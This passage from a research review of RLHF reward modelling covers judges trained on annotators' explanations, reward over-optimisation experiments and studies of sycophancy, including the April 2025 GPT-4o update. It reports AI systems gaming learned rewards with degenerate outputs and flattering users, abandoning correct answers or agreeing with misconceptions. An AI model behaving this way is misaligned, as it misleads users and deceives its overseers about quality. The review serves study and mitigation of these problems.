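A model that can represent a division of the score among tokens may still not learn a good one. In the experiments of Swamy and colleagues, reward models became less accurate when their score had to be a sum over tokens, and DPO's scores were less accurate still. DPO both adds up token scores and measures them relative to the SFT model, so comparing it alone with an ordinary reward model could not have shown that summing by itself reduced accuracy. The experiments separated the two effects by also testing a version that used the sum of the tokens' plain log-probabilities.

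This is good evidence against using DPO's token scores in place of a whole-answer judge, but less clear evidence against segment rewards. In both of the weaker versions, each token's score comes from its probability as the next token, so the network can't give a good summary a high score without also making it likely. Yin and colleagues' segment scores don't have this constraint. When Yin and colleagues used the average segment score as a single reward for the whole answer, PPO did about as well as with an ordinary reward model (27.2 against 27.1 per cent on AlpacaEval, 30.9 against 31.3 on Arena-Hard). The constraint may therefore do more harm than adding up the scores does. This comparison is indirect, because Yin and colleagues measured the finished policy, while Swamy and colleagues measured the reward model.

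### Reasons in words

Recent work uses the reasons people give for their choices, which rankings discard. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, Text2Grad, which matches phrases in a written critique to the parts of the answer they concern and turns them into rewards for those parts.

Hong and colleagues use written reasons differently, to train language models that judge pairs of answers. Such a model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Standard reinforcement learning rewards the model if its verdict matches a person's choice, and gives every token of the reasoning the same credit. But a wrong verdict may come from only a few words, such as those that make originality the criterion when the person cared about accuracy.

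Their dataset includes one or two sentences from the annotator explaining each choice. The program runs the same model with and without this explanation. At every position of the judge's own reasoning, it trains the version without the explanation to match the next-token probabilities of the version with it. In one example, the annotator called an answer difficult to read. Given that remark, the model assigned a probability of almost 1 to "Readability" as the next criterion, instead of dividing the probability among several criteria.

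The explanations had their greatest effect on passages that name or define a criterion, which made up 16.7 per cent of the tokens in a sample of the judges' reasoning but 44.4 per cent of the total training loss. On subjective categories, the resulting judges were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate than judges trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning remained competitive on objective categories such as mathematics, where the criterion is obvious. Results on unfamiliar test data improved further when the researchers left out the positions where the explanation had made the model most certain, possibly because the model had been memorising particular words there.

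An annotator who writes such an explanation judges the whole answer without marking individual tokens. The model infers which tokens the explanation applies to, so training can use the explanation without first reducing it to a single number. Hong and colleagues tested this only on judge models, whose verdicts are either right or wrong, not on assistants that write open-ended answers.

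## What goes wrong when the learned score is optimised (2020 to 2026)

A reward model can predict labelers' choices well and still be a poor guide for training. Researchers usually test it on answers much like the ones labelers compared. Training then moves the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, which may include rare ones that the reward model overrates.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a model that can give three answers, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a feature unrelated to quality. The feature is 1 for the worst answer and 0 for the others. The scores are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. But the SFT model gives that answer only 2 per cent of the time, and the score correctly ranks 92 per cent of pairs of different answers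 drawn from the SFT model.

The table applies the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β.

| Policy | Best answer | Middling answer | Worst answer | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

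Mild optimisation helps because it mostly moves probability from the middling answer to the best one. With a weaker penalty, the score keeps rising but quality ends up below that of the SFT model, a problem researchers call over-optimisation.

### Over-optimised summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise policies against an early version of their reward model. They trained several policies with KL penalties of different strengths, and labelers compared the policies' summaries with those Reddit users had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with their preferences.

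The researchers published samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 from the SFT model. For a 48-token summary, that is about 5.2 per token, so the policy made a typical token roughly 180 times as probable as the SFT model did. One Reddit user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with a rude demand for a change of policy, followed by "pls". Its summaries of posts about a work computer and old scars use many of the same odd phrases. The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, so the reward model had evidently learned something about content, but it also gave high scores to a style no labeler would have chosen.

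### A reward model in place of the labelers

Measuring this decline precisely would take many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model in place of people. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of those choices. They then optimised policies against a proxy and used the gold model to measure whether the answers had really improved.

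The gold score rose and then fell, and two simple formulas fitted the curves. In these formulas, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy.

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

Roughly, *a* determines how fast the answers improve at first, and *b* determines how soon the improvement reverses. The table shows the results of the second formula for invented values of *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2. A gold score of 0 is the starting policy's average, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

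| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 250 | 15.8 | −0.82 |

The score peaks where log d = a/b − 1, at a divergence of about 20. At a divergence of 148, the policy is no better than when it started, although the proxy's score would probably still be rising. In the reinforcement learning experiments, larger proxies had a smaller b and about the same a. If b were 0.15 instead of 0.2, the peak would rise from 0.90 to 1.55 and come at a divergence of 106.

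Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Training the proxy on more comparisons also made it more robust, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

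Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. If the proxy's score were the true quality plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed with the same variance, a rise of 2 in the score would bring an average rise of 1 in quality. Average quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

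One of their prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answers that a small proxy picked from larger and larger samples.

| Answers to choose from | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

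Once there were enough wrong answers in the sample, the proxy scored one of them above the right answer. But the gold model also scores "pothole" slightly above "sponge", so it is an imperfect substitute for people. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is that it can't capture the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want.

Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO-type methods, judging quality by GPT-4's preferences, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted those results too. Correcting for length did not reduce the problem and may have made it worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes combining several reward models, which should help when they make different mistakes but can't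 when they all learned the same mistake from the same labelers.

### When people prefer agreement

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. If labelers reward it, even a perfect model of their preferences will reward it.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, but when the user doubted this, it apologised and changed its answer to India. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when challenged. When users suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent, with GPT-4 the least affected.

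To find out whether human preferences encourage this, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used the descriptions to predict which answer people had chosen. Its predictions were right 71.3 per cent of the time, about as often as those of a reward model with 52 billion weights. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

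Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts stating 266 misconceptions and compared answers that corrected the user with persuasive answers that agreed. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less often for harder misconceptions.

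This was a severe test, because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 candidates for its high score, and the crowd workers could not look anything up. But they did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and a user who does may find agreement more appealing.

Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to flatter work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced some kinds of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and SFT probably contributed.

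### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By then OpenAI was combining several reward signals in reinforcement learning, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users liked an answer. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. A forum thread, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes an earlier statement by the company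 that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A simple calculation shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose an honest correction scores 0.6 higher than a flattering answer on the primary signal, but 0.4 lower on user feedback. If the two weights add up to 1, training favours the correction when user feedback has a weight below 0.6 and flattery when it has a weight above 0.6, even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave the signals or tests of each change on its own, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

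OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on what users liked. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to prefer it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of the evaluations that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy.

### How a small bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much agreement increases under the ideal KL-penalised policy. Let q be the probability that the SFT model agrees with a false claim. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers and m₀ the average over its corrections. Then

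increase in agreement = q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where Z = q m₁ + (1 − q) m₀. Agreement increases if m₁ is larger than m₀. The exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh a large number of well-scored corrections.

Suppose labelers prefer agreement 52.5 per cent of the time, which under the Bradley-Terry model is a gap of only 0.1 between the scores. If every agreeing answer has one score and every correction the other, the best policy agrees this often:

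| Agreement before | With β = 0.1 | With β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 60% |
| 30% | 54% | 98% |

A slight preference for agreement can therefore become near-certain agreement. Real training stops well short of this optimum. The same mechanism would reduce agreement if labelers slightly preferred corrections. Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tested.

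Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, question how strong the original preference is and point out that agreeing with a correct claim is not a fault. They used a language model to grade how far the answers in three datasets of human comparisons agreed with the user. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

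| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. However, excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF, a larger margin than in the example above. Because many claims in the data are valid, a reward model could also learn to favour agreement in general, including agreement with invalid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the datasets to test this.

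### Fresh comparisons and stronger penalties

If the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers, developers can collect new comparisons of the policy's current answers and use them to retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same and that k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d. The final gold score then rises by b d log k. In the example with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, a policy that moves a distance of 8 scores 0.67 with one round, 1.78 with two and 2.89 with four.

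Those figures are probably too optimistic. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeated the process with a gold model as the judge. Over-optimisation became less severe with each round, but the improvements began to level off after three and the problem never disappeared. Fresh comparisons also don't correct the labelers' own biases, since the same people will reward flattery again.

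A stronger KL penalty keeps the policy closer to answers like those the reward model was trained on. But when Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They caution that this may depend on their settings. InstructGPT's labelers rated answers higher with a small penalty than with none, which is compatible with Gao's result if the policy had moved too far in the runs without a penalty. A stronger penalty also reduces the amplification of sycophancy, but it limits what the model learns from good judgements.

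Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level, while changing the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. To use it, a developer needs to recognise when a user's claim is false, which is often the hardest part.

### Principles and rubrics

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces some of the labelers' comparisons with a model's. People write principles, which a model uses to criticise, revise and compare answers. For Claude 2, according to Sharma and colleagues, people compared answers for helpfulness and a model compared them for harmlessness.

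In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested a written instruction by adding an explicit request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. Answers picked with this version were less sycophantic than those picked with the original, but both versions did much worse than an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, when the best of 4,096 answers was picked, about 25 per cent of the ideal judge's picks were sycophantic, compared with about 75 per cent of the unmodified reward model's. An instruction to favour truth therefore helps, but the model applying it must also be able to distinguish true answers from false ones.

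The rubrics-as-rewards approach, which became more common in 2025, replaces general principles with specific criteria, much as GPT-4's rule-based reward models did for refusals. The wording of those criteria can create sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. Their prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

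They then used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with 3 billion weights. For each value, they trained one version on the original rubric and another on a rubric that favoured the opposite. After 1,000 steps, the versions trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 per cent for the opposite rubrics and 37.9 per cent for a neutral judge. The original rubric produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite for all 20 values, and the gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10. The effect is small, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, the original rubric produced more inappropriate agreement for some values and less for others.

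The four replies leave people with different amounts of judging to do.

| Reply | What people judge |
|---|---|
| Fresh comparisons | Whole answers from the current policy |
| Stronger KL penalty | The same answers as before |
| Constitutional AI | The principles, and any answers the developer still gives to labelers |
| Rubrics as rewards | The criteria, if people write or check them |

Some methods combine the last two with human comparisons. For example, Hong and colleagues trained judge models on people's choices and written reasons.

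### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labelers whose preferences InstructGPT learned were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases, so the researchers' own views, and indirectly OpenAI's, also shaped the data. For most of the project, the customers whose prompts OpenAI used had been picked from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards the employees' networks. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they acknowledged that the customers did not represent everyone affected by language models.

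Stiennon and colleagues had already warned against treating researchers' labels as the standard where people disagree about good behaviour. They suggested that developers hire labelers from the groups a model will affect and include them in defining what is good. The choice of labelers seems to matter, since the preference for agreement was weakest in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. But that dataset also differed in its prompts and instructions. Principles and rubrics have the same problem, because somebody has to write them.

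Another possibility, which Ouyang and colleagues raised, is to build models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* similarly says that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". But adapting to users can make a model more sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before each question, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points.
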